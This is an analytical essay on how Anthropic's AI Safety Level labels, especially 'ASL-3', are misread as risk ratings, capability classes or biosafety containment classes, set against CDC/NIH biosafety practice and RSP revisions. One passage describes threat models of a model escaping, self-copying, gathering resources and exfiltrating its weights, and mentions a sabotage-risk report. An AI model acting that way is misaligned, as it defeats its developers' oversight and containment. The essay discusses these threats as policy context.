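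Anthropic's 2026 releases also included two advances that a reader waiting for the label to reach 4 would have missed. In April, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview, but described its protections by comparison with ASL-3. In September, it found that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

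The 2026 policy mentions SL4, which is easy to mistake for ASL-4 but is a level on a separate security scale from the research organisation RAND. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that the more serious thresholds would probably call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

### Claims that a Claude model is ASL-4

One 2026 example of this kind of claim comes from the website AI Prompt Packs, a weak source. The site reports that internal tests of Claude Mythos 5 triggered Anthropic's "ASL-4 safety protocol", and that Anthropic therefore chose not to release the model publicly. It describes a scale from ASL-2 to ASL-5, with ASL-5 meaning "catastrophic risk".

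Anthropic had no ASL-4 protocol to trigger, because it had dropped that level from its policy months before it released Mythos 5. It described the model's weapons classifiers as "ASL-3". The description of ASL-5 does not match the 2023 table, which left that row blank. AI Prompt Packs describes ASL-4 as a level for models that could cause significant harm if misused, which is closer to what Anthropic wrote about ASL-3 in 2023.

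Anthropic did restrict both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and AI Prompt Packs seems to have inferred a higher safety level from those restrictions. But the restriction on Mythos Preview did not come from the scaling policy, and the model underlying Mythos 5 was also available to the general public as Fable 5.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the weapons findings better by describing what the model can do. It reports that Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could not substitute for human experts in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to make them. These are separate questions, and a single level number would not show that Anthropic answered them differently.

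The securities filing of November 2026, which put Anthropic past its automated-research threshold, would better support a claim that the company had "reached ASL-4." Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic would probably then have needed ASL-4 security, which it had never fully specified.

That is a serious point about how the policy has changed, but it does not make any Claude model ASL-4. The finding did not depend on the abilities of any one released model, and Anthropic has not announced any protections called ASL-4. An accurate headline would have been that Anthropic had met its threshold for automated AI research, with no level number.

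## The label read as a biosafety containment class

Anthropic modelled its numbering loosely on biosafety levels (BSLs), which are sets of precautions for laboratories that work with infectious organisms. The comparison can mislead readers about access. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 to customers from the day it put the model under ASL-3, but a reader who knows about BSLs may picture an ASL-3 model sealed inside a secure building like a dangerous microbe. Laboratory practice also helps explain the label, because biologists use one set of numbers for organisms and another for precautions.

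### What a biosafety level requires

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) define the biosafety levels in a joint manual first published in 1984. The current edition is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, and adds to the requirements of the level below. The following outline draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, and *Biosafety Levels* by ASPR, the US government's health emergency office.

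| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Handwashing, gloves, no food or drink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease; moderate risk | Limited access, self-closing doors, a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or release droplets into the air |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Safety cabinets for all work with live organisms, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
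| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment; also related organisms whose risk is unknown | Air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets, airlocks, a shower on the way out, decontamination of all waste |

A laboratory chooses a level for each planned experiment after a risk assessment, so the organism alone does not determine the level. CDC and NIH call this assessment the core principle of their manual because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. The assessors consider what the organism can do, which steps of the work could expose someone to it, how likely exposure is to cause an infection, and how serious that infection would be. According to ABSA International, the manual's sixth edition divides the assessment into six steps and treats it as a continuing process that should involve biosafety professionals and the institution's leaders. Stony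 Brook University, for example, strongly recommends that its researchers have a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the university's biosafety committee review their chosen safeguards.

### Risk groups

An organism's risk group is a number that rates how dangerous the organism itself is. The University of Oregon's training slides, *Safety Considerations*, outline the NIH risk groups, which depend on what an organism can do to a healthy adult. Risk Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Groups 3 and 4 both cover serious or lethal disease, but there is usually no vaccine or treatment for Risk Group 4.

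NIH's current guidelines list organisms by risk group in one appendix and describe laboratory requirements in another. An organism's risk group number often matches the laboratory's biosafety level (BSL), so researchers usually handle Risk Group 2 organisms in a BSL-2 laboratory. But Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* notes that researchers can safely work with some Risk Group 3 organisms at BSL-2 under certain conditions.

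Biologists also confuse risk groups with biosafety levels. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to present the two together in its manual, and people wrongly concluded that an organism's risk group fixed the laboratory's biosafety level. In its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, WHO asks laboratories to balance precautions against the actual risk, case by case. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when it stopped using numbered levels to set out what future models would need.

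### One virus at several levels

The biosafety level for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, depends on the work being done. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens*, written during the pandemic, recommended different precautions for different tasks. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) relaxed several of those precautions.

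| Work with SARS-CoV-2 | Pandemic guidance | Minimum since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine diagnostic tests | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Concentrating the virus from sewage | BSL-2 laboratory with one-way airflow and BSL-3 precautions | BSL-2 |
| Growing the virus in cell culture | BSL-3 | BSL-2 |
| Infecting laboratory animals | Animal BSL-3 | Animal BSL-2 |

Under the pandemic guidance, a hospital could test a patient's sample for SARS-CoV-2 at BSL-2, but a researcher needed a BSL-3 laboratory to grow live virus from the same sample. Many diagnostic steps use material in which the virus is already inactive, while culture produces more live virus. SARS-CoV-2 therefore had no single biosafety level, because the level required depended on the task.

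Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* reports that NIH first placed the virus in Risk Group 3, so laboratories that ran routine tests were handling a Risk Group 3 virus at BSL-2. NIH moved it to Risk Group 2 when CDC changed its advice after a review of the virus's current characteristics and its impact on the population. An organism's risk group can therefore change too. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that a model's level might fall if the world's defences improved.

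The new biosafety levels are only minimums. CDC still expects laboratories to assess each activity and to consider further precautions for work that creates aerosols, genetically modifies the virus or uses large volumes. It also warns against applying the relaxed advice to other coronaviruses.

### Containment in the 2023 policy

The misreading is understandable, because Anthropic said in version 1.0 of its policy that it had modelled the levels on the US government's standards for "handling of dangerous biological materials". The summary table also had a column headed "Containment Measures", and each level kept the measures of those below it, as biosafety levels do. The weapons risks that later led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 include biological weapons, which makes AI safety levels and biosafety levels even easier to confuse.

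The *Biosafety Levels* entry on the reference website You On AI Encyclopedia describes biosafety levels as four tiers of containment and the AI Safety Levels as "the extension of this approach to a new domain". This is a fair account of where the idea came from, but someone who has just read about airlocks and protective suits could easily assume that Anthropic keeps its higher-level models in similar isolation.

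Anthropic meant something narrower by "containment". It defined containment risks as those that come from "merely possessing" a powerful model. For example, a thief could steal a model and use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or a model could escape on its own while Anthropic was using it internally. Anthropic called the risks from people using a model "deployment risks". Containment measures determined when Anthropic could train a model and store its weights, and deployment measures determined when it could let people use the model.

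Escape was the example that more closely resembled a laboratory hazard, but Anthropic did not expect it at ASL-3. It thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the outside world or to get past even simple security protecting its own weights. It saw only a small risk that a stolen model could spread by itself if someone later found better ways to improve it. The ASL-3 containment measures therefore dealt mainly with theft. Anthropic promised to secure the weights and code, and to share its training methods only with employees who needed to know them. It also listed defining and testing for ASL-4 under containment, although this would not physically confine anything.

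Anthropic's early ideas for ASL-4 precautions came closer to those of a high-security laboratory. The company imagined models that could copy themselves and gather resources indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them. Possible precautions included secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, and alarms that would shut a system down if it tried to copy out its weights. These were only guesses, and they do not describe the protections around any model released under ASL-3.

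### "ASL-3 model" and "Level 3 organism"

The biosafety comparison supports Anthropic's current definition of the label, in which ASL-3 refers to the protections around a model. BSL-3 similarly refers to a laboratory's practices, equipment and building. Virginia Tech tells its researchers that a biosafety level is "not a designation, or synonym, for the organism(s) being used", and ASL-3 is likewise not a designation or synonym for the model.

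According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a number that describes an organism is a risk group, while a number that describes a room, procedure or cabinet is a biosafety level. The magazine therefore considers "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error and a likely sign that someone has skipped the risk assessment. "An ASL-3 model" has the same form, because it attaches a number for precautions to the model itself, as though the number were a risk group.

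Biologists classify organisms by risk group and containment measures by biosafety level, but Anthropic at first used a single set of ASL numbers for both purposes. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government proposals, repeated the comparison with biosafety levels but said that ASL-3 "refers to systems" that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy, which is how a biologist would define a risk group. The October 2024 policy moved closer to biological practice by separating the two. Capability Thresholds corresponded to risk groups, though they described single abilities and did not sort whole models into classes, and the ASL Standards still corresponded to biosafety levels.

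Policy researchers have also used the label as a risk group. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, discusses a possible ASL-4 threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year for "societal risk". A model "would be classed as ASL-4" if its risk before any protections exceeded that figure. The ASL-3 threshold would be a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. The proposal is coherent, but the ASL number would then describe how dangerous the model was before Anthropic added any protections. IAPS was mainly concerned that Anthropic's thresholds were too hard to verify and probably too high, and its leading recommendation does not depend on the comparison with biosafety.

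Biosafety levels, like AI Safety Levels, can also be assigned as a precaution when the risk is uncertain. BSL-4 covers some organisms with an unknown risk of transmission if they are related to organisms known to be dangerous. A laboratory can handle such an organism at BSL-4 without having shown that it is deadly, just as Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model could significantly help someone make a weapon.

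The opposite problem arises when a laboratory does not know which pathogen it is handling. *BMBL 6th Edition Updates* (Cornish, 2025) describes a US patient in 2024 who had Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever found in western Africa. Three institutions saw the patient, and specimens went to three more before anyone suspected the disease. Investigators identified 34 workers at six laboratories as contacts. The 23 they classed as high-risk had to stay away from work for 21 days. Five of the patient's contacts developed possible symptoms, but all tested negative for the virus.

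Nobody could have told from the biosafety level of those laboratories that Lassa virus was inside. An ASL-2 label has the same weakness, because tests can miss a model's dangerous ability. Clinical laboratories reduce the problem by taking basic precautions with every specimen, whether or not they suspect an infection. Anthropic's rule is narrower, since it helps only if the tests raise enough doubt about a model.

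### What ASL-3 keeps in

A BSL-3 laboratory protects people largely by keeping them away from the organism. Few people may enter, and the doors and airflow are designed to keep the organism inside. Under ASL-3, Anthropic lets very large numbers of people interact with a model. The weights stay secured on computers run by Anthropic or its partners, while users send requests and receive answers, and safeguards are meant to block dangerous requests.

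A harmful answer and a stolen model are therefore different failures. In version 1.0's terms, the eleven-month gap in the weapons classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a deployment failure, while theft of the weights would be a more lasting containment failure. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that publishing an ASL-3 model's weights might make the required safety tests difficult or impossible to pass, because users could train the safeguards away.

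Someone who took ASL-3 for a containment class would also expect the same restrictions on every model with the label, but Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 is not.

Biosafety levels are also mainly a defence against accidents, such as spills, needle injuries and invisible aerosols, while ASL-3 is mainly a defence against people who want to do harm. Biologists call this second kind of protection biosecurity. ABSA International describes laboratory biosecurity as measures to prevent the loss, theft or deliberate misuse of biological material, technology or research information. The US manual covers biosecurity in a separate section, which discusses staff vetting, control of materials and cybersecurity. These measures resemble the ASL-3 Security Standard much more closely than safety cabinets and protective suits do. "Biosecurity level" would have been a more accurate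 model for the name, but the four numbered levels belong to biosafety.

Another difference is that a biosafety level applies to a particular piece of work, so a lab can handle the same virus at BSL-2 in one room and BSL-3 in another. Anthropic announces one label for a whole model, even though the protections vary by subject. A biologist might have given each use its own level, as the CDC did for work with SARS-CoV-2, but "ASL-3 model" gives only the higher number.

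Anthropic pointed out another difference in version 1.0, which is that its higher levels were for AI systems nobody had built. Biologists sometimes face unfamiliar hazards too, including organisms that people have designed, so the difference is partly in who decides what to do about such hazards.

### Who sets and enforces the levels

The US biosafety manual is an advisory document, not a law. In its foreword, CDC says it is "not intended to be a regulatory document", but recognises that some people use it as one. Its recommendations become binding through other rules, such as the conditions on a research grant, and those rules differ by institution and country. So a BSL number alone does not show that a government inspector has approved a laboratory.

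US research institutions nevertheless face outside pressure that Anthropic does not face under its own policy. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its current rules on genetic research to cover biological hazards more generally, and it took comments on the draft until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, even for research that NIH does not fund. Other institutions could follow it voluntarily.

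Under the draft, a biosafety committee of at least five people would assess for itself what level a project needs, unless the project falls into a category with lighter oversight. At least two members would have to come from outside the institution, and nobody could help approve a project they were involved in. The institution would have to publish the committee's minutes and its incident reports. If the institution broke the rules, NIH could add conditions to its funding or end it.

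| | Biosafety levels at NIH-funded institutions, under the draft | AI Safety Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | CDC and NIH | Anthropic |
| Who decides the level | The institution's biosafety committee, and NIH in some cases | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 and 2025 policies |
| Who checks the work | The committee or staff it appoints | Mostly Anthropic; outsiders have reviewed some Risk Reports |
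| Penalty for a breach | Possible loss of funding | None from outside under the policy itself |

Both biosafety oversight and version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy use internal checks. A biosafety committee may draw most of its members from the institution whose research it reviews, and much of the routine checking is internal. Under version 1.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter and point out any shortcomings. Anthropic also promised to give employees a way to report violations anonymously by the time it reached ASL-3. It suggested that outside audits should support an ASL-4 programme but did not require them for ASL-3.

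Laboratories also report some biological accidents to the government's Federal Select Agent Program, which monitors workers' exposure to 68 especially dangerous organisms and toxins. According to Cornish, clinical laboratories sent it 103 reports covering 551 exposures in 2021. All but one of the reports involved work outside primary containment equipment such as safety cabinets. These figures show that accidents remain common enough to matter even in an established system, but they also let people outside the laboratories count them.

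The draft would give NIH the final say over some of the hardest containment decisions. If a new organism had no established risk group or containment level, the committee would have to ask NIH to set the minimum level and could not approve the work until NIH replied. It would also need NIH's permission to lower the minimum for a Risk Group 3 or 4 organism, unless NIH had already approved the change. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, would have let the company return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 without outside approval.

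## Whether Anthropic's own wording causes the misreadings

Readers and reporters could be to blame for these misreadings, because they did not use the available definition. Anthropic could also be to blame, because it has often used the label in ways that do not fit its own definition. Or the question may hardly matter, if protections follow a model's abilities so closely that "an ASL-3 model" gives people roughly the right idea. Few people have argued for any of these views at length, but someone has come close to defending each one.

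### The case against the readers

Anthropic began defining ASLs as safeguards seven months before it released any model under ASL-3. It described the ASL-3 Standard in the glossary to version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, as safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". A reporter who looked this up would have learned that ASL-3 is a set of safeguards and that doubt about a model is enough to require them.

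Anthropic mostly kept to the definition when it announced its decisions. The abstract of the Claude 4 system card ends with the decision to deploy Opus 4 "under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard". In a table of harmless-response rates for harmful requests, Anthropic listed Opus 4 twice, once alone and once "with ASL-3 safeguards", so ASL-3 there must mean something Anthropic adds to a model. The rate was 98.43% for the model alone and 98.76% with the safeguards, which blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts.

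Several writers described ASL-3 correctly. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic had put tighter security measures around Opus 4, and described ASL-3 as a pair of standards for deployment and security. *claude 4 you safety and alignment*, a commentary on the release, describes Anthropic as "imposing their ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4". AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an AI policy database, summarises ASLs as standards. The Axios report could therefore have avoided describing Level 3 as "significantly higher risk".

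Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but comments in a personal capacity, comes closest to defending this view. In an earlier argument about when the company would pause development, he told a critic that "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP". He was discussing the first policy, published in 2023, which he thought clearly included an "evaluation-based definition of ASL-3". Anyone who took his advice and read it would have learned that ASL-3 referred to a kind of model, a meaning Anthropic dropped a year later.

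Careful reading helped only people who had the right edition. Axios seems to have used the wrong one, since its phrase about higher risk probably came from Anthropic's 2023 diagram.

### The case against Anthropic

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote "we classify Claude 2 as ASL-2" and added that the same was probably true of other companies' leading models. Anthropic had no control over the protections around those models, so it must have been classifying the models themselves. This fit one of the meanings it gave "ASL" at the time.

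After October 2024 it was no longer consistent, but Anthropic went on using the label loosely, often in the same documents in which it used it strictly:

| Document | Fits the definition | Departs from it or blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version 2.1, March 2025 | All models "must meet the ASL-2 Deployment and Security Standards" | "ASL-N models" |
| ASL-3 activation report, May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 "did not require ASL-3 protections" | Future models might be "meeting this threshold", just after a mention of the ASL-3 Standard |
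| Claude 4 system card, May 2025 | Opus 4 released "under the ASL-3 Standard" | "ASL-3 risks", "ASL-4 capabilities", "the ASL-3 bar" |
| Transparency Hub, June 2025 | "Under ASL-3 protections" | "ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities" |
| Transparency Hub, late 2026 | Opus 5.5 deployed "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" | Sonnet 5 deployed "under CB-1 capabilities" |

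Some of these examples are weak evidence against Anthropic. "ASL-N models" appears in a changelog entry about an old promise, and Anthropic may have reused the promise's wording. The Transparency Hub's description of the ASL-2 Standard as "the same safety level as our previous Sonnet 3.7 model" is correct, because the two models had the same standard. But it could mislead readers who take "safety level" in its everyday sense into thinking the two models were equally safe.

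The introduction to version 2.1 is stronger evidence, because Anthropic said there that ASL Standards "correspond with a particular level of risk". A reader who then called ASL-3 a level of risk would have made only a small mistake.

The system card does more to encourage the capability reading. Anthropic wrote there that it could rule out "ASL-4 capabilities" in Opus 4 but not "ASL-3 capabilities". A sympathetic reader could take "ASL-3 capabilities" as short for "capabilities that would call for ASL-3 protections", which is probably what Anthropic meant.

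Expanding the phrase this way does not always work, though. In an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) wrote of "our ASL-4 AI R&D capability threshold". The threshold was AI R&D-4, which called for ASL-3 security, so a reader who expanded the phrase would have wrongly expected ASL-4 protections. Anthropic had used similar names in the system card five months earlier.

Anthropic's executives also explained the level by describing what the model might do. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Obsolete reported. Kaplan hedged the claim and did not misuse the label. But a journalist could easily attach the number to the ability he described, because it is easier to picture than the safeguards.

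Anthropic's wording improved in 2026. Most of the Transparency Hub's entries for models released from July onwards name the protections and the assumed abilities separately. Readers can learn from the one-sentence example for Opus 5.5 that ASL-3 is a set of protections and that Anthropic is making an assumption about the model's abilities.

Other entries are less careful. In the one for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic presented it as a settled finding that the underlying model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". The scaling policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was taking the precaution of treating the model as over the threshold for known kinds of biological weapons.

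Even the careful wording leaves out differences between safeguards, as it did for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it deployed both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "with ASL-3 protections", but Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research.

Anthropic can correct ambiguous language when readers point it out. Version 3.0 of the policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic, this could mean either that AI systems would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic meant the first and reworded the threshold in version 3.1, less than six weeks later.

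The nearest equivalent for the safety levels is the appendix on ASLs in the current policy. Anthropic writes there that earlier editions defined the levels "with specific lists of required controls", but doesn't mention that the first edition also defined them as classes of models. A reader has to go to the changelog to learn that. The appendix would be more useful to someone puzzled by an old article if it explained that the phrase "an ASL-3 model" used to be correct.

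### The case that the shorthand is harmless

Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2023, when it said that referring to a model by the level of protection its abilities required was "colloquially useful." The shorthand is brief and often leads to true beliefs. Someone who heard in May 2025 that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model and Sonnet 4 an ASL-2 model might have concluded that Opus 4 had more knowledge of dangerous biology and stronger safeguards. Both conclusions were correct, regardless of which one the person thought the label referred to.

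Specialists can also simplify the policy without weakening their analysis. Williams and Freund write that the old policy "defined capability levels and corresponding safety and security mitigations". This pairs each capability level with a set of protections, although the policy's thresholds did not match protections so neatly. They do not argue that this simplification is harmless, but it does not undermine their explanation of why Anthropic changed the policy.

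The argument depends on a model's protections closely matching its abilities, and they now match less closely than before. The small Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has the same weapons protections as Opus 5. The shorthand also leaves out Anthropic's uncertainty, which was the main thing to know about Opus 4. That uncertainty may not matter to someone deciding whether to use Claude for accounting, but it should matter to a legislator who wants to know whether AI can already help people make weapons.

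Readers' comments show some confusion. One commenter on the Obsolete article about the release quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but was still "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. In a forum discussion of the same article, other readers struggled to work out which AI research threshold required which level, and an Anthropic employee agreed that the thresholds and terminology were confusing.

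These readers were attentive and had the relevant text in front of them, so laziness doesn't explain their confusion. But they had also chosen to read a company policy in detail. Most readers never get far enough to be confused in this way, and a few comments are weak evidence of what those readers believe.

### The dispute over "ASL-3 models"

The wording mattered most in May 2025, when critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 evaluations "before we first train ASL-3 models". Anthropic had explained in brackets in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that training ASL-3 models meant continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations.

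Whether the release of Opus 4 would have broken that promise depends on what "ASL-3 model" means:

- If it means a model whose abilities require ASL-3 protections, nobody knew whether Opus 4 was one.
- If it means a model that triggers the ASL-3 evaluations, the answer is unclear. Opus 4 passed the mark for ruling a model in on one virology task, but by then Anthropic had replaced the pre-set tests of 2023 with a broader judgement.
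- If it means a model released under ASL-3 protections, Opus 4 was plainly one.

The commenter who was confused about the two ways of reaching ASL-3 also asked whether Anthropic had "technically" kept its original commitment. Obsolete assumed that the commitment applied because Anthropic was treating Opus 4 "as an ASL-3 model". Its subtitle described Opus 4 as a model that Anthropic had "classified as risky", which repeats the misreading of the label as a danger rating, although the article accurately reports that the protections were precautionary.

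By then, Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise in version 2.1, on the grounds that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels.

The same version also contained a less-noticed new promise that Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. In practice, the change therefore shortened Anthropic's lead time. The 2023 policy required it to define the ASL-4 evaluations while its models were still at ASL-2, whereas the 2025 policy let it leave the ASL-4 safeguards unspecified until a model was about to need them.

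Anthropic's reason accurately describes its thresholds. AI R&D-4, for example, required only the security half of ASL-3, so a single scale of levels would have misdescribed it. But Anthropic kept grouping its tests by level. The Claude 4 system card put one set of weapons evaluations under the heading "AI Safety Level 3" and another under "AI Safety Level 4". The ASL-4 set tested whether the model could answer complex questions about engineering harmless organisms, carry out computational biology tasks, and help experts come up with and design weapons.

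Obsolete was right that the policy contained no detailed warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4, but Anthropic did have ASL-4 evaluations and had run them on Opus 4. However, Anthropic called its work on ASL-4 threats "still preliminary", and publishing the tests on release day does not show that it had defined them before training the model, as the 2023 promise required.

Critics also objected to how quietly Anthropic had made the change. Anthropic recorded it and the reason for it in the changelog at the back of the policy. But on its public page of updates, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to review its thresholds but not the commitment it had dropped. Someone who read only that page would have thought Anthropic had added a promise. When Obsolete asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, although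 the changelog entry recording the dropped commitment is from March 2025.

Obsolete raised the larger question of what a voluntary commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In another discussion of the Obsolete article, one reader suggested that the 2023 text might have been Anthropic's best plan at the time, which it could reasonably revise. Someone replied that Anthropic had chosen the word "commit", though they thought the change itself was "small potatoes" and objected mainly to the principle.

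If Anthropic had worded its 2023 promise to apply to the release of any model under ASL-3 protections, the promise would clearly have covered Opus 4. People would still have disagreed about whether Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the promise.

The dispute also shows how hard the old usage is to give up. Hubinger, who heads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in the company's defense that Opus 4 "was not ASL-4". Under the policy then in force, ASL-4 described the safeguards a model needed or had, not the model itself. It is hard to blame reporters for using the same wording when he used it in a dispute over the policy's exact terms.

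### Definitions and common use

Part of the disagreement is about what determines a term's meaning. Anthropic coined "ASL", so its own definition is the standard for what it promises when it says a model is under the ASL-3 Standard, even if newspapers use the term more strictly. But people may not understand the term as Anthropic defines it, because they learn most words from examples rather than glossaries, and many of the examples of this one came from Anthropic.

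Anthropic bears most of the responsibility for the capability reading, because it defined the levels by capability in 2023 and kept writing about "ASL-3 capabilities" after it had changed the definition. Anthropic and journalists share responsibility for the danger reading more evenly. Anthropic linked its standards to levels of risk, but journalists left out the mention of weapons and connected the label to blackmail, a connection Anthropic had not made.

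Reporters are mainly responsible for treating the labels as scores out of four, since Anthropic never set a highest level, though its 2023 diagram made the mistake easy. Anthropic encouraged people to read the labels as biosafety levels by borrowing the numbering and the word "containment", but it explained from the start that the comparison was loose.

### How to test whether the label misleads

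The articles, policies and comments discussed here show how people write about the label, but none of them includes data on what ordinary readers think it means. They therefore don't establish whether the shorthand misleads those readers.

A simple experiment could test whether the wording causes the misreadings. Researchers would show people a short news item about a new model and randomly vary one sentence. One group would read that the company had released "an ASL-3 model", a second that it had released the model "under the ASL-3 Standard", and a third that it had added safeguards against weapons misuse, with no level number. Half of each group would also see a one-sentence definition. In the first two groups it would define the levels, and in the third it would describe the safeguards without numbering them.

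The questions should have answers that researchers can check. Did the company find that the model can help someone make a weapon? Could the company remove the extra protections without changing the model? Can the public use the model? Participants should also say whether they would use the model at work and how much it worries them, because a misunderstanding that changes no decision or attitude may not matter much.

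If careless reading is the main problem, people who see the definition should do well whichever sentence they get. If the wording is at fault, more people should answer wrongly after reading "an ASL-3 model" than after reading "under the ASL-3 Standard", perhaps even among those who saw the definition. If the shorthand is harmless, the groups should make similar decisions and be about equally worried, even if they define the label differently. The study would need about 390 people for each sentence, or roughly 1,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 60% to 50% at the 5% significance level.

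This would show whether the phrase misleads, but not where reporters got it. To find that out, researchers could collect coverage of Opus 4 and note which Anthropic document each writer relied on, counting copies of the Axios sentence as a single error. If the mistakes came mostly from writers who used the 2023 announcement, the cause would probably be outdated material. If writers who used the 2025 system card made just as many, Anthropic's later wording would be the more likely cause.
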